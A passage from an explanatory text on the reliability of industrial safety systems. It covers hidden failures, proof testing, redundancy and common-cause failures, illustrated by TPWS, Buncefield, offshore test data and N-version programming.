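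The Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015) attributes the fall in risk to three overlapping measures: TPWS, an industry-wide campaign against signal overruns, and the withdrawal of older carriages. The pattern of overruns does suggest that TPWS's automatic braking contributed. Drivers passed 291 signals at danger in 2014 and, according to the *Annual Health and Safety Report* from RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, 306 in 2024/25. Overruns remained common while fatal accidents from them became very rare, which is the result to expect from a system that stops trains after a driver's mistake.

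The strategy also shows that a safety function can be much less reliable in use than its equipment figures suggest. It reports that TPWS is available about 99.98 per cent of the time, but the industry's risk model assumes that TPWS fails on 2 per cent of demands, a hundred times more than unavailability alone would imply. The 2 per cent allows for drivers who cancel the braking and carry on without permission, and for trains running with the system wrongly switched off. As a PFDavg, 2 per cent would fall in the SIL 1 band.

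Even with a 98 per cent success rate, TPWS removes less than 98 per cent of the risk, because it covers only some locations and does not monitor speed continuously. RSSB's *Train Protection Strategy* (2024) estimates that it reduces the risk from overruns, speeding and buffer collisions by 60 per cent, with equipment on about 40 per cent of the network.

The absolute benefit was small relative to the cost, because drivers rarely pass red signals and few overruns end in a collision. Evans estimates that over 20 years TPWS would cost £550 million and bring safety benefits worth £99 million, including prevented damage and disruption. For the more comprehensive American system, the federal railway regulator estimated five cents of safety benefit per dollar spent. Legislators in Britain and the United States still made the systems compulsory.

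Britain's 25 years without a fatal collision between trains ended on 21 October 2024 at Talerddig in Wales, on a line with the more advanced European Train Control System. One passenger died. According to the accident investigators' report, RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026), one train ran about 1,080 metres past its intended stopping point on slippery rails and hit another head-on. Its automatic sander, which should have improved the grip, failed, probably because of electrical faults, and the driver did not use the manual one. The brakes stayed on, but the train did not slow down on the steep downhill track beyond the passing loop.

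## Hidden failures, self-diagnosis and proof testing

A train's automatic sander, like the one that failed at Talerddig, operates only when the wheels slip. If it breaks in dry weather, the train runs as before, and the crew may discover the fault only when they need sand. Most protective equipment has this weakness. A failed production pump stops output, so somebody repairs it, but a shutdown valve that seizes open lets fluid flow as normal, and the fault can go unnoticed for months.

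### Detected and undetected failures

Engineers split a device's failure rate λ, the expected number of failures per hour, into three parts:

λ = λS + λDD + λDU

λS is the rate of safe failures, such as a burnt-out coil that lets a shutdown valve spring closed. λDD is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic self-checks detect. λDU is the rate of dangerous undetected failures, which disable the safety function and stay hidden until a test or a demand reveals them. Diagnostic coverage is the detected share of the dangerous failure rate:

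DC = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

Suppose a shutdown function has a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a diagnostic coverage of 60 per cent. The undetected 40 per cent gives λDU = 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one hidden failure in about 143 years. A site with 143 such functions would have, on average, about one hidden failure a year.

Coverage weights each kind of fault by how often it happens, so a self-check that detects nine out of ten kinds of fault still has poor coverage if the tenth kind accounts for most faults.

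Electronics are fairly easy to check automatically. A safety PLC can test its own memory and compare the results of two processors. It can also switch an output off for under a millisecond, long enough to confirm that the output transistor still opens but too short for the downstream contactor to react. Valves are harder to check. A circuit can confirm that current flows through a valve's coil, but only moving the stem shows whether it has stuck after three years in one position.

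Detecting a dangerous failure is useful only if somebody or something responds. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper from the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, recommends alerting the user to a mild failure and bringing the system to a safe state after a dangerous one. Some plants raise an alarm and keep running during the repair. If each repair takes 24 hours, detected failures disable the function in the example for about 0.003 per cent of the time (1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 24), which is negligible. If each alarm went unanswered for six months, they would disable it for about 0.5 per cent of the time.

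### From a failure rate to a probability

Suppose a proof test has just shown that the function works, and hidden failures occur at the constant rate λDU. The probability that the function has failed by time t is

1 − e^(−λDU × t) ≈ λDU × t

as long as the product is small. This probability rises in a nearly straight line, from zero after one test to λDU × T just before the next, where T is the interval between tests. A demand can come at any moment, so PFDavg is the average over the interval:

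PFDavg ≈ (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λDU × t dt = λDU × T / 2

The factor of one half appears because, as with the guard switch earlier, a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average.

With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and the example gives

PFDavg ≈ 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻³,

which is in the SIL 2 band. The same hardware would fall in the SIL 3 band if technicians tested it every three months, and in the SIL 1 band if nobody tested it for 15 years. The maintenance schedule therefore matters as much as the equipment.

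The formula also requires demands to be independent of failures. A hard frost could violate this condition by stiffening a valve and upsetting the process on the same night.

### Tests that miss some failures

So far the calculation has assumed perfect tests. In practice a technician might inject a false high-pressure signal into the logic and watch the valve close. This exercises the logic and the valve but gives no information about the pressure sensor. The share of hidden failures that a test can find is its proof-test coverage, C. The other failures accumulate until a demand reveals them or somebody overhauls or replaces the equipment. If that happens after a time L, then

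PFDavg ≈ C × λDU × T/2 + (1 − C) × λDU × L/2.

If yearly tests find 70 per cent of hidden failures and the equipment has a 15-year life, the failures the tests find add about 0.0025 to the average probability of failure on demand, and the failures they miss add about 0.0158. The total is about 0.018, five times the figure for perfect tests, and the function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

Nearly nine tenths of the total comes from failures that the tests cannot find, so testing twice as often would reduce PFDavg only to 1.7 × 10⁻². A complete overhaul every five years would reduce it to about 7.7 × 10⁻³, back in the SIL 2 band. Because PFDavg is an average, it also doesn't show that the function becomes steadily less reliable, failing on about 0.35 per cent of demands in its first year and about 3.3 per cent in its fifteenth.

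These equations are approximations, and the calculation methods mentioned earlier do not always agree closely. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) compares a longer version of the equation above with three other methods: fault trees, which show how component failures combine; Markov models, which track how the system moves between working and failed states; and simulations of 100 million random histories.

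For a single channel with a six-monthly test that finds 90 per cent of hidden failures, all four results lay between 7.41 × 10⁻³ and 7.46 × 10⁻³. The 10 per cent of failures that the test misses account for nearly two thirds of each result, because they can stay hidden for the full eight years of the calculation.

The methods differed more when failure rates were higher and tests were poorer. Fault trees gave results up to 3.5 per cent higher than Markov models, and the equations up to 28.5 per cent higher than the simulations. These cases exceeded the limit beyond which Brissaud and Oliveira had said their equations become unreliable. The errors were at least on the cautious side. A 28.5 per cent difference is also small beside the factor of five between perfect tests and 70 per cent coverage in the earlier example, so getting a realistic coverage figure matters more than improving the method.

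### Testing a valve without closing it

A complete test can reveal hidden failures, but *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) points out that complete tests are expensive and often stop production. Some devices work only once, so a test destroys them, and a fully realistic test of a toxic gas detector requires toxic gas.

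Partial-stroke testing is a compromise for testing shutdown valves while the plant keeps running. The valve moves a small part of the way towards closed and then returns. A mechanical stop or a timed signal keeps it from going further. The movement shows that the valve has not seized, but not that it would close completely or seal tightly.

Suppose the example plant can close its valve fully only during a major shutdown every four years, and that all the hidden failures are valve failures. PFDavg would then be 1.4 × 10⁻², in the SIL 1 band. If a partial stroke every three months finds 60 per cent of these failures, PFDavg falls to about 6 × 10⁻³, in the SIL 2 band. The method appeals to owners because they gain a safety level without an extra shutdown.

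Calculations can show larger gains. Brissaud and colleagues calculate the effect of partial tests on a system with six oxygen transmitters, any two of which are enough. The partial tests find 42 per cent of transmitter failures. Adding one every three months to the yearly full test cuts PFDavg from about 1.0 × 10⁻² to 2.1 × 10⁻³, a factor of five. The same schedule would improve a single transmitter by only about 30 per cent. The rest of the gain comes from redundancy, because five transmitters must fail before the function does, and the calculation treats their failures as independent. Moving the partial tests towards the end of the year improves the result by about another 10 per cent at no extra cost, because more failures have accumulated by then.

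### When testing does harm

Tests can also cause failures. A partial-stroke test that moves the valve too far shuts the plant down, so some operators leave the feature switched off.

A test may also take the function out of service while the plant is running. If each test lasts two hours, the function is unavailable for a fraction 2/T of the time. Adding this to λDU × T/2 gives a total that is smallest when

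T = √(4/λDU) ≈ 2,200 hours,

or about three months. Testing more often than that would make the function less available, unless the plant has some other protection during the test.

The worst outcome is that the technician leaves the function disabled after the test, for example by forgetting to reopen the valve that connects the sensor to the process. If this happens in one test out of 200 and lasts until the next test, it adds 5 × 10⁻³ to PFDavg. More frequent testing does not reduce that contribution, because each extra test is another chance to make the mistake.

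### What tests find offshore

All these calculations need a failure rate, which engineers take from manufacturers or from databases such as OREDA, a pool of maintenance records from oil and gas companies. The rate on a device's certificate often comes from an analysis of its components, and that analysis may leave out failures caused by dirt, corrosion and maintenance errors. Rates measured by testing installed equipment include these failures, at least those the tests can detect.

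Norway publishes such results every year. *Risikonivå i norsk petroleumsvirksomhet* (2026), a risk survey by the offshore regulator Havtil, collects test results from the companies that operate the country's oil and gas installations. The table shows the 2025 results for production installations. The norm is the highest failure fraction the industry considers acceptable.

| Equipment | Tests | Failures | Overall fraction | Mean across installations | Industry norm |
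|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 33,004 | 42 | 0.13% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 17,386 | 51 | 0.29% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves | 1,316 | 10 | 0.76% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves | 3,279 | 36 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Pressure relief valves | 5,028 | 111 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Downhole safety valves | 7,316 | 205 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2% |

Riser valves shut off the pipes that connect an installation to the seabed, and blowdown valves release pressure in an emergency. Valves of every type failed more often than detectors, which fits the earlier finding that valves contributed most of the risk in the hydraulic press. Of the ten riser valve failures, seven were failures in closing tests and three were leaks, which a partial-stroke test would have missed.

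The overall failure fraction can differ a good deal from the mean across installations, because the mean gives every installation equal weight. Installations with riser valves carried out only 19 tests each on average, so a single failure puts a typical installation far above the 1 per cent norm. Nine of the 70 installations exceeded the norm in 2025. Since 2007, 33 have averaged above it, which is harder to explain by chance.

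A test failure fraction estimates λDU × T, the probability of failure at the end of the test interval, which is about twice the PFDavg. If operators tested each riser valve once a year, the overall fraction of 0.76 per cent would imply a λDU of about 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a PFDavg of about 3.8 × 10⁻³, close to the worked example. With only ten failures, the true rate could easily be half or twice this estimate. Havtil notes that more frequent testing should lower the fraction even if the equipment is no better, so comparisons between operators with different test intervals can mislead.

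In 2002 about 0.9 per cent of gas detector tests found a failure, three times the fraction in 2025. Operators now carry out far fewer tests, which they attribute partly to longer intervals between them. Longer intervals should raise the fraction of tests that find a failure, so the fall suggests that the detectors have become more reliable, unless reporting has changed.

Actual test intervals can also be longer than planned. Havtil (2026) reports in its English summary that the total backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. The safety-critical part of the backlog fell somewhat, but several installations still missed their own schedules for safety-critical maintenance. In the formula, doubling the actual interval doubles PFDavg, even if the design assumed a shorter interval.

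### Machines with no stated test interval

Evidence from factories is thinner. *Machinery Safety Survey Results* (Hutter, 2015) describes a questionnaire that a committee of the US National Safety Council sent to more than 3,000 safety professionals in 2013. More than 77 per cent of respondents said that the supplier of their machines gave no interval for testing the interlocks, and twelve knew of an injury caused by an interlock failure. But only 111 people replied, fewer than 4 per cent of those asked, and people with an interest in interlocks may have been more likely to answer. The survey shows that missing test intervals are a real problem, but not how common they are.

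The omission matters little for a guard that workers open 20 times a shift, provided the controller checks that the switch responds each time. It matters much more for a hatch opened once a year to clear a blockage. Hutter cites a summary of an older edition of ISO 13849, which required one type of self-testing circuit to run at least 100 tests for every demand. At that ratio, the chance that a demand comes before the test detects a detectable failure is about one in 200.

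### Buncefield

The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, on 11 December 2005 involved a known fault that nobody had properly repaired and a hidden fault that routine testing could create. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, through which HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulate major hazards.

The previous evening, petrol from a pipeline began to fill Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. At 3.05 a.m. the gauge stuck, so the level on the control-room screen stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. The gauge's three high-level alarms all used the same reading, so none could sound, and the supervisors normally relied on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full.

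A separate high-level switch near the top of the tank should then have closed the pipeline valves automatically, but it failed. At 5.37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. Somebody pressed the fire alarm at 6.01. This started the firewater pump, which probably produced the spark that ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion and fire injured over 40 people and engulfed more than 20 tanks, but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion. Courts ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

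The switch failed because of a missing padlock. To test it, a technician raised a lever that lifted a magnet to the position it would reach in an overfull tank. In the manufacturer's older design, the lever rested in a slot, and a padlock provided extra security. The newer design had no slot, so only the padlock held the lever horizontal. Without it, the lever could drop under the weight of the mechanism, and the magnet could not rise far enough to operate the switch.

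The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain this to its customers. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that fitted the switch in July 2004, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. A technician could therefore raise the lever, see the switch respond, record a pass and leave the switch disabled. According to the investigators, the periodic tests left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, notes that maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, but operating staff said it did not.

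The depot's schedule called for testing the switches every month. With the λDU of the worked example, monthly testing gives a PFDavg of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band, but the actual probability of failure was 1 while the lever was down.

The gauge had failed visibly, sticking 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell, whose staff never found the cause. Nobody recorded these failures in the depot's defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Each time it stuck during filling, the switch might have been the only automatic protection against an overflow, so the switch could have been needed far more often than once a year, the maximum that low-demand calculations allow.

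Staff at the depot had also kept using tanks whose switches they knew had failed. They knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use for almost three months before a new switch was fitted. Tank 911, a very busy tank, ran for at least nine months without a working switch. Nine months in ten years is 7.5 per cent of the time, which is enough by itself to put a safety function in the SIL 1 band.

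The Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for stronger systems to keep fuel inside the tanks. TAV made a simpler change to its switch, adding a pin that stops the lever from falling even if a technician forgets the padlock.

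## Redundancy, voting and failures with a common cause

Redundancy means having more devices than the function needs, and it works well only when the devices fail for separate reasons. A second high-level switch on Tank 912 might have prevented the Buncefield explosion, but it might also have failed along with the first, because the same contractor would probably have left off its padlock too.

### Voting

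A channel is a device, or a chain of devices, that can carry out a safety function by itself. In M-out-of-N voting, written MooN, the function works as long as at least M of the N channels work. A single pressure sensor is 1oo1. Two sensors are 1oo2 if either can trip the plant and 2oo2 if both must agree. Three sensors with a majority vote are 2oo3.

Take the shutdown function from the earlier examples, with a λDU of 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests. One channel has a PFDavg of 3.5 × 10⁻³. A 1oo2 pair fails only when both channels have failed, which has a probability of about (λDU × t)² at time t if they fail independently. Averaged over the test interval T, this gives

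PFDavg ≈ (λDU × T)² / 3 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵,

about 200 times better than one channel. Squaring the single-channel average would give a quarter instead of a third, which is too low, because both channels are at their least reliable just before the same test. Brissaud and Oliveira warn against this shortcut: the probabilities have to be combined first and averaged afterwards.

A 2oo2 pair fails if either channel fails, so its PFDavg is twice that of one channel. A 2oo3 group fails if any two channels fail. Three different pairs can do that, so its PFDavg is three times that of the 1oo2 pair.

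The arrangements rank differently on spurious trips. Suppose each channel gives a false trip signal once every ten years on average, and technicians repair the channel within 24 hours. A 1oo2 pair then causes a spurious trip about once every five years. A 2oo2 pair causes one only if the second channel gives a false signal before technicians have repaired the first.

| Voting | Dangerous failures that disable it | PFDavg | Average time between spurious trips |
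|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | the only channel | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 10 years |
| 1oo2 | both channels | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 years |
| 2oo2 | either channel | 7.0 × 10⁻³ | 18,000 years |
| 2oo3 | any two of three | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 6,000 years |

Process plants often choose 2oo3 for their sensors because it is nearly as safe as 1oo2 and rarely stops production unnecessarily. Technicians can also take one sensor out for repair while the other two stay in service. But every figure for more than one channel assumes that the channels fail independently, and the last two figures in the right-hand column are not believable.

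### How a safety PLC compares its channels

A typical safety PLC has two processors that read the same inputs, run the same program and exchange results every cycle. Each controls one of two switches wired in series in the output circuit, so either processor can cut the power. If their results differ, the controller goes to its safe state. Some designs add self-tests that can identify the faulty processor and let the plant run on the other for a limited time. Controllers with three processors can outvote one that disagrees with the other two and raise an alarm.

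The controller has to tolerate small differences. For example, two contacts on a guard switch never change at exactly the same instant, so the controller allows a short discrepancy time before treating a mismatch as a fault.

Wiring several guards in series can defeat the comparison between channels. Suppose a machine has three guards, each with a two-contact switch. To save inputs, the builder wires one contact from every switch in series into one channel of a safety relay, and the other contacts in series into the other channel. A contact on guard A then welds shut. When a worker opens guard A, only one channel switches off. The machine stops, and the relay detects the mismatch and blocks the restart. The worker then opens and closes guard B, which has two working contacts. Both channels switch off and back on together, which clears the mismatch, and the relay may permit a start even though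 the contact on guard A is still welded.

Engineers call this fault masking. Guard A now depends on one contact, and if that contact fails too, the machine will run with the guard open. Engineers can prevent masking by giving each switch its own pair of inputs or by using electronic switches that test themselves.

Even with good wiring, comparing the two processors' outputs detects only differences between them. If the shared program contains a design error, both processors compute the same wrong answer and the comparison misses it.

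### The beta factor

The usual way to include common-cause failures in the calculation is the beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures that strike all channels together. It splits the failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β) × λDU, and a shared part, β × λDU. Redundancy gives no protection against the shared part, which behaves like a single channel:

PFDavg (1oo2) ≈ ((1 − β) × λDU × T)² / 3 + β × λDU × T / 2.

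With β at 10 per cent, independent failures contribute 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and common-cause failures contribute 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 96 per cent of the remaining risk. The total is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, only about 10 times better than one channel. The pair therefore drops from the SIL 4 band to the SIL 3 band.

Adding more channels hardly helps after that. A third channel, with any one of the three able to trip the plant, would lower PFDavg only to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. The 2oo3 group has a PFDavg of 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is now 7 per cent higher than that of 1oo2 rather than three times as high. Spurious trip rates change even more. If a tenth of false signals affect all channels at once, both 2oo2 and 2oo3 trip the plant about once a century.

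Testing the two channels six months apart, instead of on the same day, cuts the average time a shared failure stays hidden from six months to three, provided that a technician who finds one channel failed checks the other immediately. This roughly halves PFDavg, and each channel still gets only one test a year.

The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every component in a group. In a group of four valves, a common cause may disable only two or three. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a study for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a refinement that adjusts β for the voting arrangement.

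### Where beta values come from

Designers often take β from a checklist in part 6 of IEC 61508. The checklist has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as the physical separation of the channels, the training of maintenance staff, and control of temperature and humidity. The score gives a β between 0.5 and 5 per cent for logic, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and final elements. Hauge and colleagues criticise the checklist as insensitive, because a designer can move two redundant components further apart and get the same β. They also note that some questions are hard to answer during design.

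They estimated β from operating experience instead. With staff from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications covering three to four years, looking for similar devices that had failed from the same cause at around the same time. They counted only dangerous undetected failures.

| Equipment | β in the 2013 handbook | Suggested β | Common-cause failures | All hidden failures | Devices |
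|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% | 23 | 44 | 458 |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 15% | 32 | 112 | 1,746 |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% | 20 | 74 | 2,239 |
| Fire detectors | 7% | 15% | 19 | 65 | 5,921 |
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% | 68 | 279 | 1,120 |
| Blowdown valves | 5% | 12% | 17 | 73 | 228 |
| Pressure relief valves | 5% | 11% | 32 | 148 | 2,356 |

All the suggested values are at least twice those in the industry's own handbook and exceed the checklist's 10 per cent maximum. In the worked example, raising the value from 5 to 12 per cent increases the PFDavg of a 1oo2 pair from 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴.

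These estimates are uncertain, because the 211 common-cause failures in the table came from only 55 events. They also depend heavily on the counting method. Of 54 hidden failures in level transmitters, 13 came from three events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24 per cent. Treating each event as the failure of one pair gives 13 per cent, and a formula that allows for the size of the group gives 18 per cent. Hauge and colleagues chose 15 per cent for all process transmitters.

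The counts may overstate β, because many of the valves that failed together belonged to different safety functions and so were not backups for each other. The counts omit logic units, because the installations did not label them well enough for their failures to be traced.

β also varies widely around the average from site to site. For shutdown valves, it ranged from 5 per cent at one installation to 40 per cent at another. At 40 per cent, the pair in the example has a PFDavg of 1.4 × 10⁻³, which puts it in the SIL 2 band, the same as a single channel. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) updates the earlier handbook's figures, but no average will fit every site.

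The individual events are mostly mundane. Eleven shutdown valves failed because they were designed to open on loss of power, when the function needed valves that close. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test together, and the same six failed again two years later. Ten blowdown valves failed because their air supply tubing leaked. Hauge and colleagues attribute about 45 per cent of the common-cause problems in shutdown valves to design, 35 per cent to operation, maintenance and modification, and 20 per cent to the environment. Staff had not recorded many of these events as common-cause failures, and often replaced a detector or lubricated a valve without looking for the cause.

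Some apparent common-cause failures are failures of one shared component. During a fire at one site, several shutdown valves closed too slowly. The same hydraulic unit powered all of them, and it probably had air left in its lines after an overhaul. Hauge and colleagues recommend modelling such a unit separately, as an additional source of failure. Similarly, Buncefield's three high-level alarms all relied on one gauge.

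### The nuclear record

The nuclear industry has collected this kind of data for much longer. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports on the database that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the US nuclear regulator. In data from 1997 to 2015, about 2 per cent of failure events in groups of two redundant components disabled both from a shared cause, compared with 4 per cent in data from 1991 to 2005.

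This measure counts events rather than failed components, so it differs slightly from β. If 2 events in 100 disable both components, they account for 4 of the 102 component failures, and β is about 4 per cent. That is still at most a third of the values suggested for offshore equipment. Nuclear plants may have better defences, but the methods also differ. For example, the American analysts give partial weight to events in which components were only degraded, while the Norwegian team looked for failures across whole populations of similar devices.

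Averages are misleading here too. Ma and Kvarfordt's highest value is for travelling screens, the moving meshes that keep debris out of cooling-water intakes. In groups of two screens, about 15 per cent of blockages caused by extreme environmental conditions involve both, which is unsurprising because they stand in the same water. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, found that starting estimates based only on valves were 20 to 100 per cent above the general average, while those for pumps and generators were 40 to 70 per cent below it.

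Common-cause events have become much rarer. The database contains 164 events for 1997 to 2001, about 33 a year, and 13 for 2017 to 2020, about three a year. Complete failures of a whole group fell from five a year to one every two years. Ma and colleagues expect the decline to make future estimates harder, because there will be too few events to analyse.

### Diversity

The main defence against common causes, apart from removing them, is to make the channels different. Designers can vary the hardware, as with the two opposite-acting guard switches on the hydraulic press.

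Redundant channels can also measure different variables. A reactor that loses cooling gets hotter and its pressure rises, so one channel can measure temperature and the other pressure. A deposit that insulates the temperature sensor then leaves the pressure channel unaffected. Two instruments for the same variable, such as liquid level, can also use different principles. A float sits deeper in a lighter liquid, while a radar gauge measures the distance to the surface, so a change in density affects them differently.

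Maintenance can also be diverse. If one technician calibrates all the level transmitters on a vessel with the same wrong setting, they all fail together, even if their electronics differ. Having different technicians service the transmitters, or servicing them on different days, makes this less likely.

Hauge and colleagues point out that diversity makes human error more likely, because technicians at a site with more types of device work on each type less often and are less familiar with it. They think diversity is most useful for difficult measurements such as level. It is less useful for pressure transmitters and valves, which perform more consistently across operating conditions, but valves contribute much of the risk.

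### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Copies of a program contain the same faults, so running several copies does not protect against those faults. In N-version programming, separate people or teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Its advocates expected the versions to fail independently, like separate pieces of hardware. If they did, a developer could build a very reliable system from moderately reliable programs.

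Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million.

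Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent at the observed rates. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson regard these as mistakes about numerical analysis and geometry, not the result of an unclear specification. Programs from different universities also failed together, so common teaching does not explain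 the shared failures.

In their published counts, an average single version failed 702 times in the million tests. The same counts imply that if three versions were picked at random, two or more would have failed together on about 37 tests. If failures had been independent, that number would have been about one. Voting would therefore have made the system about 19 times more reliable, compared with more than 600 times if failures had been independent. Similarly, in the hardware example, common causes reduced the benefit of a second channel from a factor of 200 to a factor of 10.

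A pair of versions does better in a system that can stop safely whenever they disagree. The two versions in a random pair failed together on only about 13 tests in a million. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results.

One objection to the experiment is that the programmers were students, not professionals. Knight and Leveson reply that most were about to become professionals, and that the most experienced real-time programmer among them also produced several faults found in other versions. Another objection is that the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson accept that the result may not extend to other applications, and say it does not show that N-version programming is useless. They conclude that it may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, and that its use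 where lives are at stake should wait for more evidence.

Defenders can fairly answer that a 19-fold improvement is still worth having. It is harder to say whether it is the best use of the money. Six of the 27 single versions had no failures, so the effort spent on three programs might have produced one excellent program, but nobody could have known in advance which version to choose. Almost two decades later, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) still described the correlation of faults as a debatable topic. Language models have since made extra versions so cheap that people have started experimenting with the method again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

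### Digital protection in nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor's protection system usually has several redundant divisions, and in a digital system they may all run the same software. A hidden design fault could therefore disable every division when the reactor must shut down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats this possibility separately from ordinary component failures because traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely it is.

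A 1993 NRC policy required a diverse backup wherever such a failure could disable a safety function. An advantage of this rule was that nobody had to estimate the probability of a software fault. The commissioners relaxed it in May 2023, and NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains to the agency's reviewers how to apply the new version. An applicant must now show that a common-cause failure is reasonably prevented, that the plant can cope with it, or that it adds little risk. An applicant who cannot justify other measures against a significant failure must still provide a diverse backup.

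The backup can be an existing system outside the digital one, or an operator with a manual control if there is enough time to act. It need not be another computer of the same grade. The control room must normally also have displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail from the same cause, although the applicant can propose an equally safe alternative.

An applicant can avoid further analysis of a common-cause failure by building diversity into the digital system itself. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone, and the parts may not share power supplies, memory, communications or maintenance tools if a failure in the shared item could disable that function. The NRC also warns against relying only on a published method for scoring diversity, because nobody has benchmarked it.

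Exhaustive testing is another solution, at least for very simple devices. It has to cover every combination of inputs, every sequence of those combinations and every path through the logic. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million combinations, which a computer can test quickly. But it has about a trillion sequences of two successive combinations, so the method soon becomes impractical unless the device's memory of past inputs is very limited.

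The analysis has to include unwanted actions as well as failures to act. In an NRC example, an emergency cooling system starts only partly, but the control room receives a signal that it has started fully. Operators may need longer to recognise and correct this than if the system had not started at all.

The newer policy lets a plant avoid the expense and complexity of a second system where it would add little safety. But a risk-based argument needs an estimate of how often digital channels fail together, and the long record of pumps, valves and screens is a poor guide to software. Ma and colleagues report that Idaho National Laboratory began exploring in 2024 whether operating experience could supply such estimates. They distinguish the failure of redundant digital channels from a single digital fault that disables several pieces of equipment, and recommend modelling the second directly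 as a dependency, without a beta-style factor.

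## Errors in specifications, software and modifications

Some safety functions fail even though every part works. O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter from the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes a low-pressure alarm on a water supply used for firefighting. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm never sounded. The alarm measured pressure, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

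Engineers call this a systematic failure. It results from an error in specification, design, installation or modification, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Redundancy and proof tests work well against random hardware failures, which occur at unpredictable times, but do little against systematic ones. A second pressure alarm on the same pipe would also have stayed silent, and a technician who tested the first by lowering the pressure would have recorded a pass.

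All software faults are systematic. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, notes that programs do not wear out, so their faults are present from the start. Failures can still look random, because a program fails only on certain inputs and nobody knows when those inputs will arrive. That is why engineers can give a program a probability of failure.

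### Thirty-four incidents

In 1995 HSE sorted 34 control system incidents by the stage at which the primary cause arose. The second edition of HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept this analysis unchanged. The percentages below come from FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, and the counts are the whole numbers out of 34 that match them.

| Origin of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
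|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

In 22 of the 34 cases, the main error came before the system entered normal service.

The sample is small, and HSE chose cases to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. Even if the incidents were a random sample, 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share of about 30 to 60 per cent. The scheme also has no separate category for components that wore out, so it cannot show how common systematic failures are compared with random ones.

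HSE planned a successor study that would cover more incidents and be organised around IEC 61508 (Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, 2002, *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*). The project's first product, HSE's *Learning from incidents involving E/E/PE systems*, was a method for analysing incidents rather than a new count.

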